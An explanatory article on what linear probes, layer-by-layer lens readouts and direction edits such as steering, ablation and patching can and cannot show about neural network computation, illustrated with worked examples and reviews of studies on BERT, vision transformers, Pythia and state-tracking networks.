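# What linear probes and direction interventions can and cannot show about how a neural network computes

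## What probes, layer-by-layer readouts and direction edits measure

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a variable from the numbers inside a neural network, while the network stays fixed. The variable might be a word's part of speech, a film review's sentiment or the colour of a piece on a game board. A successful probe also identifies a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers can then shift the numbers along that direction and see whether the network's output changes. Combining these two steps is now a standard method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

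Training a probe and editing a direction both take little compute and produce a number, which is much of their appeal. But a good probe followed by a successful edit does not establish that the network computes the variable at this layer and uses it to produce its answer, as people often conclude. That conclusion combines several claims that neither experiment tests.

### Activations and the parts that write them

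An activation is the vector of numbers a network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. The positions are tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model and usually image patches in a vision model. Each activation in a mid-sized language model contains a few thousand numbers.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) compares the stream to a shared memory. At the first layer, the stream encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed unembedding matrix, W_U, to score every token in the vocabulary, and predicts the next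 token from these scores.

A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every position it can attend to, multiplies the streams at those positions by a matrix, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at its own position. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. "Reading" the stream means only taking it as input, and "writing" to it means only adding output to it.

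### Training a probe and checking it

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, stores the activation h at one layer and position for each input, and labels each input with the variable's value. For a yes-or-no variable, the probe is typically a logistic regression. It computes the probability of "yes" as σ(wᵀh + b), where wᵀh is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b. Dividing w by its length gives the probe's direction v. If the probe predicts well, the variable is linearly decodable.

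A probe's accuracy on its training examples is useless as evidence, because a probe on an activation with 4,000 numbers has 4,000 weights to adjust, enough to fit almost any labelling of 4,000 examples perfectly. Researchers therefore score the probe on held-out inputs, which were not used to fit it. They also compare it with the same probe on an untrained network. A network with random weights still passes along a scrambled copy of its input, from which a probe can often recover a lot, so only the accuracy above this baseline can be attributed to training the network.

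In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check on how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. The linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it had a much larger capacity to memorise.

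The control can also reverse a ranking of layers based on accuracy alone. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher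 than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, measured in AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure).

### Why "the information is present" says little

We learn very little from a probe that passes all these checks if we conclude only that the layer contains information about the variable, which is the usual summary, and mean "information" in its technical sense.

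The mutual information between a variable T and an activation R is I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Processing cannot add information (the data-processing inequality), and the network computes its activations from the input S, so I(T;R) cannot exceed I(T;S). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the two quantities are equal. Activations are vectors of real numbers, so two different sentences will almost never produce identical ones. In principle, one could therefore recover a sentence from its activations, which means the inequality also holds in the other direction. It follows that every layer has exactly as much information about grammar as the text does, and this can be shown without training a probe.

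A layer can make a variable easier for a linear probe to read without adding information about it. Suppose the input is two bits, a and b, and the variable is whether they differ. The input fully determines the variable, but a linear probe on (a, b) can get at most three of the four cases right. If a layer also computes the product ab, a linear probe on (a, b, ab) can get all four right, because the variable equals a + b − 2ab.

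Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and complain that the field has no rigorous definition of it. They estimated how much information about parts of speech a probe could extract in eleven languages from BERT, a Google language model whose activations depend on the whole sentence, and from fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs. By the inequality, BERT's activations must contain at least as much of this information as the fastText vectors, but the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages because the information was harder to extract with finite data.

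They also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a look-up table, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. A less powerful probe also gives only a looser lower bound on the information, so they would always use the most accurate probe available. That choice makes sense for measuring total information, but then the answer is known before the experiment. A weak probe is more suitable for testing what later parts of the network could pick up in a single step. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise. It counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total accounts for the probe's complexity, so a probe that has to memorise needs more bits.

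Linear probes are a natural choice partly because a transformer itself reads many of its activations linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that attention heads pass content on through a matrix and that the unembedding is also a matrix. They prove that whatever the network decodes through such an interface must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. In their most useful experiment, they replaced the usual linear output head of a two-layer transformer with a nonlinear one and trained the network on division modulo 97. The head reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some other training runs, the network happened to learn a more regular arrangement, and the linear probe succeeded too. So a failed linear probe does not show that a variable is missing, or even that the network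 ignores it. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make the related point that in ordinary networks the final layer has to keep classes linearly separable for the output to work, but the middle layers do not.

### Reading layer by layer

A stage-wise readout applies the same kind of readout at every layer, or at every saved training checkpoint, to see where a variable becomes readable. Accuracy at a single position can rise from one layer to the next because attention heads have brought in information from other positions, but if the readout covers the whole sequence, a rise can only mean that the layers have rearranged information that was already there.

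The logit lens, the best-known readout of this kind, needs no training. Published by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, it treats the stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one: lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)), where norm is the model's final rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. This gives a ranked list of tokens for each layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens on models that miscount the characters in a word. The study reads the stream twice per layer, just before the attention heads and just before the MLP, follows the score of the correct count, and locates the point where the network suppresses it.

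Readers can easily infer too much from the lens's output. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats a high lens score as evidence of what the model represents, not of what causes its output, and pairs every readout with an edit.

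The logit lens also works badly in middle layers, because it assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) recounts that the tuned lens was introduced in 2023 to fix this failure, which was attributed to a rotated basis. The tuned lens fits a correction for each layer by regression, replacing h with Ah + b before the unembedding. This repairs the readout, but the regression also picks up correlations in the text. If certain words usually follow mentions of basketball players, the tuned lens can report those words before the network has computed them.

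The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues avoids regression. A Jacobian is the table of how much each number in one vector moves when each number in another moves slightly. The lens averages the Jacobians from layer ℓ to the final layer over a thousand prompts, over positions t and over all later positions t′:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], and lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The Jacobian lens estimates what the network would become more likely to output, now or later, if the activation changed slightly. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, and researchers can edit activations along it, for instance by swapping an activation's coordinates on two such directions. The lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also derives that averaging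 favours directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay the same across contexts, so the lens tends to miss directions that matter only in special contexts.

Anthropic developed the lens and asked for an outside assessment. The resulting assessment, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, says the lens probably misses some concepts and reports others that are not there. In the comments on the review, one reader describes testing whether the lens could detect a model silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, compared with 0.690 for a word-counting baseline, and the gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

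*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another version, the "Geometric Lens", and Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extend the Jacobian lens to models that take images and text. They also apply it to checkpoints saved during training. Concepts in the image became readable early, but the models learned to reliably select the concept the question asked for only later. Tracking readability alone would have dated this ability too early.

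### Three edits on a two-number activation

Tools now often combine reading and editing. *MicroLens* (2026), a viewer for the residual stream, lets users read and edit each layer and position so that they can test what they read. Nearly all the edits in this literature are variants of three formulas, and an example with two numbers is enough to show how they work.

The direction v = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The activation h = (2, 1) has coordinate vᵀh = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along v.

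Steering, or adding a vector, replaces h with h + αv. With α = 3, the new activation is (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4), and its coordinate along v rises from 2 to 5. The experimenter picks α, so the new coordinate may be one that no real input would produce.

The simplest ablation projects out a direction v by replacing h with h − vvᵀh. For v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), vvᵀh is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose coordinate along v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Everything perpendicular to v is unchanged, so if the variable is also represented there, a newly trained probe will find it again. Subspace erasure therefore repeats the step until no newly trained linear probe succeeds.

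An interchange takes the new value from a second input. With h_b from the base run and h_s from the source run, the edit is h_b + vvᵀ(h_s − h_b). Let h_b = (2, 1) and h_s = (3, 4). The difference is (1, 3), its coordinate along v is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, and the result is (2, 1) + 3v = (3.8, 3.4). This is the same vector as before. An interchange is a steering edit whose strength comes from a real input. Whole-state patching would replace h_b with all of h_s, giving (3, 4). It needs no direction and no training, but it carries over every difference between the two inputs at that site. Distributed alignment search uses the interchange formula and learns v by optimising the edit's effect on the output.

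If adding αv changes the output, something downstream overlaps with v, but this does not show that anything downstream reads v itself. Adding αv shifts a later component's weighted sum wᵀh by α times wᵀv, so it affects any component with nonzero wᵀv. In the steering example, the sum for a component with w = (1, 0), which uses only the first number, goes from 2 to 3.8.

When v comes from a probe, editing along it can also change quantities other than the one the probe reads, even if the probe is perfect. Suppose a variable z enters the activation along (1, 0) and an unrelated quantity n along (1, 1), so that h = (z + n, n). The probe that recovers z perfectly subtracts the second number from the first, so it points along (1, −1). Adding (0.5, −0.5) to h raises the probe's reading of z by 1, but later layers receive exactly what they would have received if z had gone up by 1 and n had gone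 down by 0.5. A direction is intervention-faithful if edits along it change the output as a real change in the variable would, and a perfect probe's direction does not always meet this condition.

### Which evidence answers which question

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next.

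Probes and lens readouts measure what can be decoded from a layer's activations. In the paper's example, a probe predicts the sentiment of a text from layer 12 with 92% accuracy on held-out data. This supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12. It does not show that layer 12 represents sentiment, let alone computes it, because the probe would be just as accurate if the rest of the network never used the information.

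Steering, ablation and patching test causal effects by changing a network's activations. If the output varies with α when an activation h is replaced by h + αv, then changing h along the direction v influences the behaviour, at least on the prompts tested. The change may affect several concepts at once, and other directions may work equally well. Even if v is sufficient to produce an answer, it may not be necessary, since the network may have a second route to the same answer.

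The third rung concerns what the model would have answered in a single case, given the prompt and the actual output, if the activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues hold that patching cannot answer this without a model of what stays fixed. This is the least convincing part of their scheme. A network without random sampling does the same arithmetic every time, so rerunning the prompt with one activation replaced seems to answer the question directly. Their paper itself lists it as an open problem when patching and counterfactuals coincide in transformers. The requirement is better justified for claims that a component is necessary, or that a circuit is the only one, because no single rerun can rule out the alternatives.

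To measure how often papers claim more than their evidence supports, they examined 186 claims from 50 papers. They found that 53.5% used wording that implied a higher rung of evidence than the method provided, typically "encodes" or "the circuit". The figure falls to 47.0% if phrases that may be mere convention are not counted as overstatements. Language models annotated the claims and agreed only moderately on how strong each one was, and a hedged "may encode" counted as "encodes". These percentages therefore describe the papers' wording and don't measure how many findings are wrong.

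The ladder does not cover how a network computes something. The review of the Jacobian lens distinguishes methods that find variables from methods that find algorithms, and places the lens firmly in the first group. Davies and Khakzar make nearly the same distinction, between what a network represents and what operations it performs. Adding this distinction divides the claim that a network computes and uses a variable into five questions.

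1. Can the variable be read? A probe or a lens answers this, provided that it comes with held-out data and a baseline.

2. Does the behaviour depend on it? Only an edit can tell. Adding or interchanging tests whether a change in the variable is enough to change the output. Whether the network needs the variable is a separate matter, and requires removing it.

3. Which components write it? The stream is a sum, so its coordinate vᵀh splits exactly into one contribution from each head and MLP layer, plus the initial embedding. Direct logit attribution, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, does the same for the final answer by passing one component's output through the unembedding. This is still bookkeeping on observed runs. Switching the component off and measuring the coordinate again is the causal test, and even that can mislead if other components make up the loss.

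4. Which components read it, and by what function? One edit rarely settles this. Suppose a unit outputs vᵀh − 4 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. At h = (2, 1) the coordinate is 2 and the output 0. Projecting v out leaves the output at 0, so the direction looks unused, while adding 3v raises the output to 1, so it looks used. To learn that the unit applies a threshold, a researcher has to set the coordinate to many values and record the response at each.

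5. How much of the behaviour does this explain? An edit that flips the answer on 60% of prompts leaves the other 40% to account for, and an edit that flips every answer may still bypass the route the network normally takes. Causal scrubbing, which Joshi and colleagues place on the third rung, is a stricter test. It replaces each activation with one from another input that the proposed account treats as equivalent, and measures how much of the original performance survives.

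## Object counts in vision transformers: where a count can be read and where it matters

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a network to count shapes in simple pictures, then probed and patched the same activations at every layer. The layers where a probe reads the count best are often not the layers where changing the activations changes the network's answer.

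### The task and the image pairs

A vision transformer has a token for each image patch and one summary token, called CLS (for "classification"), which starts out identical for every image. Attention heads bring information from the patches into CLS, and in the standard design a linear classifier computes the answer from the final CLS activation alone.

Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer, pretrained on photographs, to report how many objects an image contains, from 1 to 10. The objects are black squares covering one patch and black rectangles covering three patches, placed at random on an empty background. They used 100 images per count and held out a quarter of them for testing. The network reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test images.

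In the basic pair, one image contains a square A and a rectangle B, and the other contains only A. Huang and Chang apply whole-state patching to chosen tokens, one layer at a time, and measure the network's score for "2" minus its score for "1".

Copying B's tokens into the one-object run changes the answer from 1 to 2, and copying the blank patches' tokens from B's position into the two-object run changes it from 2 to 1. Both edits have this effect only in early layers, where a token mostly describes its own patch, so they amount to drawing or erasing a rectangle.

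Square A is in both images, but in the middle layers, copying its token from the two-object run into the one-object run raises the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy lowers it from 2 to 1. So by then A's token contains information about the rest of the image, because swapping a token that described only A would not change the answer. Copying the CLS token changes the answer only in the final layers.

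Huang and Chang took three tokens from each image: the CLS token, one random object token and one random background token. At every layer, they trained a separate ten-class linear probe on each type of token.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object token, probe accuracy | low | rising, still weak | above 90% |
| Object token, effect of patching | adds or removes that object | moves the answer towards the other image's count | none |
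| CLS token, probe accuracy | low | above 90% | high |
| CLS token, effect of patching | none | none | switches the answer |

The paper makes the form of the disagreement clear, but not its size. Its text gives no more precise accuracies than those above, and it doesn't report how often patching flips the answer. It plots score differences for the basic pair and reports that the pattern held across 20 pairs.

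### How the mismatches can arise

Some of the results in the last column follow from the architecture. After the last layer, the answer depends only on the CLS token, so editing an object token there cannot change the answer, however accurately a probe reads the count from it. For the same reason, replacing the final CLS activation with the one from the other image must produce that image's answer. The experiment's finding is where, between the first layer and the last, the answer stops depending on the object tokens and starts depending on the CLS token.

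Object tokens can contain the count even if nothing uses it there. A transformer layer applies the same matrices at every position, so heads that gather the count for the CLS token may well gather it for the other tokens too. In the final layers, probes can also read the count from background patches, which contain no object.

A probe can read the count from the CLS token at a layer where patching that token doesn't change the answer. Suppose the answer is one coordinate of the final CLS activation, rounded to the nearest whole number. By the middle layers, the CLS token has received 0.2 times the count, and later layers add 0.8 times the count from the object tokens. A probe on the middle-layer CLS token can recover the count exactly by multiplying by 5. But patching that token from a two-object image into a one-object image makes the final coordinate 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the answer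 stays 1. Patching the object tokens instead makes it 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, so the answer becomes 2.

Huang and Chang propose a preliminary explanation of this kind. They suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still reading from object tokens and writing into the CLS token, so later writing outweighs a patch to the CLS token. Blocking attention from the object tokens to the CLS token, one layer at a time, would test this, but they did not do so.

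The probe's low accuracy on middle-layer object tokens needs a different explanation, since those tokens evidently differ between one-object and two-object images. A token may hold the count plus an offset that depends on the layout. The offset would hide the count from a probe that has to work across random layouts. Within a matched pair, the layouts are nearly the same, so the offset would cancel and the patch would transfer only the difference in count. Separating ten counts is also a harder task, and the probe has only about 750 training images for activations of 768 numbers. Its low accuracy therefore does not show that the count is absent.

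### What an accuracy curve supports

Probe accuracies across the layers, even with a sharp peak, are no better evidence that the network uses the count than the accuracy of a single probe. Replacing the weights in every layer after the peak with random ones would not change the accuracies up to that point.

The accuracy curve shows that a probe of this type, trained on this much data, can extract the count from the CLS token at layer 7 but not at layer 4. It does not show where the network computes the count, because when accuracy jumps, attention may have moved a finished count there from other tokens.

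That order depends on the method used to read the count. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, using 100 pairs of dot pictures that differ in count but keep the same layout. Patching the image tokens changes the answer up to about layer 15. After that, patching the last token of the prompt changes it instead, with the largest effect at layer 23. The logit lens doesn't rank the correct number first until layers 27 and 28, well after patching takes effect. But Che and colleagues also point out that, on pictures this simple, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy before the model has processed the input. *Getting to the Point* (2026) reports the same two-stage pattern of patching effects in fine-tuned versions of this model.

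Layer-by-layer probe accuracy can at least be compared between two variables when the same kind of probe is used for both. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained one set of probes on the true count and another on the count the model would give, in four vision-language models. Accuracy levels off at earlier layers for the true count than for the model's answer. They conclude that the models often encode the right number and then answer wrongly.

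Their steering experiment is weaker support for this than it looks. In one model, they pushed activations from the probe's direction for the wrong answer towards its direction for the correct count, and accuracy rose from about 27% to about 46% on the most responsive set of images. Random directions gave no such gain. But they had to know the correct count to choose the edit, so the result shows that the direction can push the answer towards a chosen number, not that the unedited model encoded the correct count but did not use it.

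A probe can recover the correct label on every example the model gets wrong without showing where the failure occurs. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample to the idea that it would. Let the label Z be 0 or 1, let the final activation equal Z, and let the model's two output scores be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is −2 or −1, so the model always picks the first class. A probe on the activation recovers Z on every error, but Z can also be recovered from the second score. The output scores have therefore lost no information about Z, and the error comes only from the rule of picking the highest score.

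Some studies add an intervention but measure its effect only on a probe, so the same problem arises. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a vision transformer for the distance of each image patch from the camera. Removing the probe's direction raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, while removing random directions hardly changed it. But a probe that reads one direction must fail when that direction is removed, and the test did not measure whether the edit changed the network's classifications.

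### What patching leaves open

Conversely, patching shows that a token matters but not what information it carries. The two images in the basic pair differ in the number of objects, the amount of black, and where the black is. Copying the whole activation of A's token transfers whatever information it contains about all three.

Huang and Chang's larger examples suggest that an object's token does not carry a usable total. They used one image with a rectangle and three squares, and another with only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token from the first run into the second raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (of layers 0 to 11), but had no such effect from layer 9 onward. Also copying one square's token raised the answer to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but copying any two squares' tokens along with the rectangle's never produced 4. If a middle-layer object token stored "4", copying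 one should have been enough. The tokens might instead carry partial tallies, a rough sense of "more than one", or signals that direct later attention. Whole-token patching cannot distinguish these possibilities. Swapping only the component along one direction could begin to, but the study does not include such a test.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) reports a similar profile in a language model. Llama-3.3-70B played both sides of 28 research-planning conversations, and probes tested for the other speaker's expertise on a four-level scale. Probe accuracy peaked at 0.79 at layer 8 of 80 and fell close to chance by layer 40. Patching in the difference between two expertise levels had an effect of 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36, where 1 means that the source run's reading of expertise carries over completely.

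These effects are also changes in a probe's reading, here at the last layer, where expertise is barely decodable. Patching at the last layer must score 1, just as replacing the final CLS token must. A more convincing check used the model's output. Late patches replaced about one in three of the five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 replaced almost none.

### Chameleon-7B and BAGEL

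Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, gave text-only puzzles to Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models trained on both images and text. The spatial puzzle, navigate, is to follow written directions and determine whether the walker ends up back at the start. The control task is to evaluate true-or-false logical expressions. For Chameleon, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average image-token vector from the average text-token vector, then removed each activation's component along that direction.

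A probe on Chameleon's full activations distinguishes navigate prompts from logic prompts with accuracy 1.000 at all 32 layers. This is easy because the two tasks use different words, and equal accuracy at every layer can't show which layer matters. Ablation points to layer 5, where it cuts navigate accuracy by 27.6 points and raises logic accuracy by 5.6 points. Ablation at layers 0 to 4 lowers navigate accuracy by at most 6 points, and at layer 20 it doesn't lower it at all.

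However, accuracy on Navigate started at 42% and fell to about 14%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would score around 50%, so the ablated model must be giving reversed or unusable answers much of the time. Losing spatial reasoning alone would not cause that.

BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding images and for generating them, and the mismatch between what can be read and what matters is reversed. A probe using only the direction built from the understanding pathway separates the tasks with accuracy 0.729 at layer 27, clearly better than random directions, but removing that direction does not harm spatial puzzles more than control tasks. Removing the 16 main directions of the text-image difference lowers scores more on the control tasks (32.3 points) than on the spatial ones (19.7). Only removing the direction built from the generation pathway has a selective effect, lowering scores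 on the spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on the controls.

Zhang and colleagues then addressed the vocabulary problem by probing within the navigate task alone. They simulated each set of navigation instructions to get the exact end position, then probed for whether it was ahead of or behind the start. At Chameleon's layer 5, a probe on the full activation was right 84.2% of the time, against 67% for always guessing the more common answer. The direction whose removal harms the model's answers is a poor readout of this position. What that direction encodes is unknown, and Zhang and colleagues say that their tests do not identify the circuits that write or read it. Probe peaks and ablation peaks also differ in the language models Mamba and Pythia.

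### Readouts across training

Researchers usually use Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints, for readouts across training. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) probed six model sizes at eight checkpoints on tasks that contrast two kinds of answer. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 at every size. The largest model's own answer scores improved far more slowly at separating right answers from wrong ones, and their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 by step 143,000.

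Xun then added the probe's direction, at length 1, to the activation at one layer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the effect on the answer was no larger than random directions of the same length would explain. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, the answer moved the wrong way, and in one there was a gain that had vanished by the next checkpoint. About two of 48 would exceed the threshold for random directions by chance. A repeat on two sizes of another family, OLMo-2, gave similar but weaker results.

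Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. But the earliest checkpoint is step 1,000, so there is no untrained network for comparison, and training may explain little of the near-perfect probe accuracy at that step.

The fixed length of the edit also makes it harder to compare results across training. In the largest model, the typical size of an activation's coordinate along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so an edit of length 1 is about 26 times the typical size at the start of training and less than half of it at the end. Xun tried other strengths and found that the response changed little, which reduces this concern, but the early backfires could still come from pushing activations far outside their usual range.

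Ravulapalli and Chadha got a very different result with the same model family. Their prompts pair six names with six tasks, add distracting text, and ask for one name's task. When the model answered wrongly, they pushed the activation from the model's answer towards the probe's answer, by half the activation's length. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this corrected 1.9% of errors early in training and 66.8% at the end. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 15.8% to 51.1%.

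Much of the growth in repairs after step 8,000 may come from the probe choosing the right target more often, rather than from the direction gaining control over the output. The researchers also ran the edit with the correct answer supplied. At step 8,000 in the smaller model, that version repaired 239 of 298 errors, while the edit using the probe's choice repaired 56. By the end of training, the counts were 241 and 174 of 271. The activation at that layer could therefore already steer the answer by step 8,000. The saved totals don't show how much of the later growth came from better target choices, because they don't record which trials had a correct target.

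The contrast with Xun is probably due largely to the size of the edit, though the tasks and directions also differ. Xun found that readability came before steerability when using small edits, but this doesn't establish a general rule for how these models develop. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether readability began earlier than correct behaviour and found no detectable lag.

Changes in probe scores over training also depend on whether the probe is retrained. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed another model through reinforcement learning on code. The score of a probe fitted once at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the apparent drop came from using an out-of-date probe.

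## Parity, permutations and bracket depth: why deleting a probe's direction does not test need

If a network needs a variable, removing that variable from its activations should make it perform worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, built a test on this idea and applied it to BERT. Their procedure deletes dozens or hundreds of directions, but many later studies delete only a single probe's direction. That usually leaves the variable in the activations, so neither a large drop in performance nor the absence of one shows whether the network needs it.

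### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues wanted to know which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They took BERT's final activation for each word, removed one property from it, and passed the result to BERT's output layer. In their first experiment, the word was visible in the input, and BERT's accuracy was 94% before any property was removed.

They removed each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to strip gender and other protected attributes from word vectors. INLP is a form of subspace erasure and works as a loop:

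1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. The classifier has a weight matrix W with one row per class, and Wh gives the activation h a score for each class.

2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of W, which is the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0. This deletes the component of h along every row of W, so the classifier now gives all inputs the same scores.

3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again.

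4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors that a linear classifier could perfectly separate into male-associated and female-associated words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier scored 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still scored 85.0%. INLP removes only what linear probes can detect, and later layers, which are nonlinear, may make the property linearly detectable again. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers after it scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy.

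Deleting hundreds of directions from an activation of 768 numbers does damage whichever directions are chosen, so Elazar and colleagues compared each erasure with deleting the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
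| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe predicted whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this property did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal, although only a very strong correlation would be detectable with six data points.

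*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. INLP again badly damaged BERT's predictions, but random deletions did even more damage for dependency labels and fine tags. That control was probably too harsh, because random directions hardly overlap, unlike INLP's. In a variant with masked words, deleting INLP's 738 directions for dependency labels removed only 425 independent dimensions.

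Gentler methods avoid the problem. For each class, mean projection deletes the direction from the average activation of all other classes to the average activation of that class. This makes the class averages equal, so every weighted sum of the activation's numbers has the same average in every class, and a linear probe has very little information for telling the classes apart. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one such projection hides an attribute about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. LEACE, a related method, provably removes all linear information about a property.

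Using mean projection, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to delete 45 directions to remove the fine part-of-speech tags, and BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4%. With LEACE it fell to 71.0%. Deleting 45 random directions had almost no effect. So BERT's output layer does depend on part of speech, but much of the fall to 12% in the original experiment happened because the deletion also removed other information.

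### Refitting the probe after the edit

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, examined the single-direction shortcut in networks that track a running state. The network has to output the current state after every token, so the researcher always knows the variable's correct value. There are three tasks:

- Parity: the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
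- Permutations: each token either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the state is their current order, one of six.
- Bracket depth: the input is a string of two kinds of brackets, and the state is how many brackets are open, up to 10. For "([]" the correct outputs are 1, 2 and 1.

Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network on each of the three tasks, with four random seeds for each kind, for a total of 60 networks. The five kinds were a transformer; Mamba and Mamba-2, which update a running state from token to token and have no attention heads; and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each activation in these networks consists of 128 numbers.

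The check is easy to run. Jiang trained a probe, deleted its direction, and trained a new probe on the edited activations. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. Both exceptions were Mamba networks trained on parity, and the accuracy changed much in only one of them. A probe for several classes uses several directions, and new probes also recovered the accuracy after Jiang deleted all of those directions.

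Jiang explains this with an activation made of two numbers, both equal to a yes-or-no variable y, so h = (y, y). Suppose the probe uses only the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If later layers use the first number, the network fails even though y is still available. If they use the second, the network works as before, even though it may depend on y completely.

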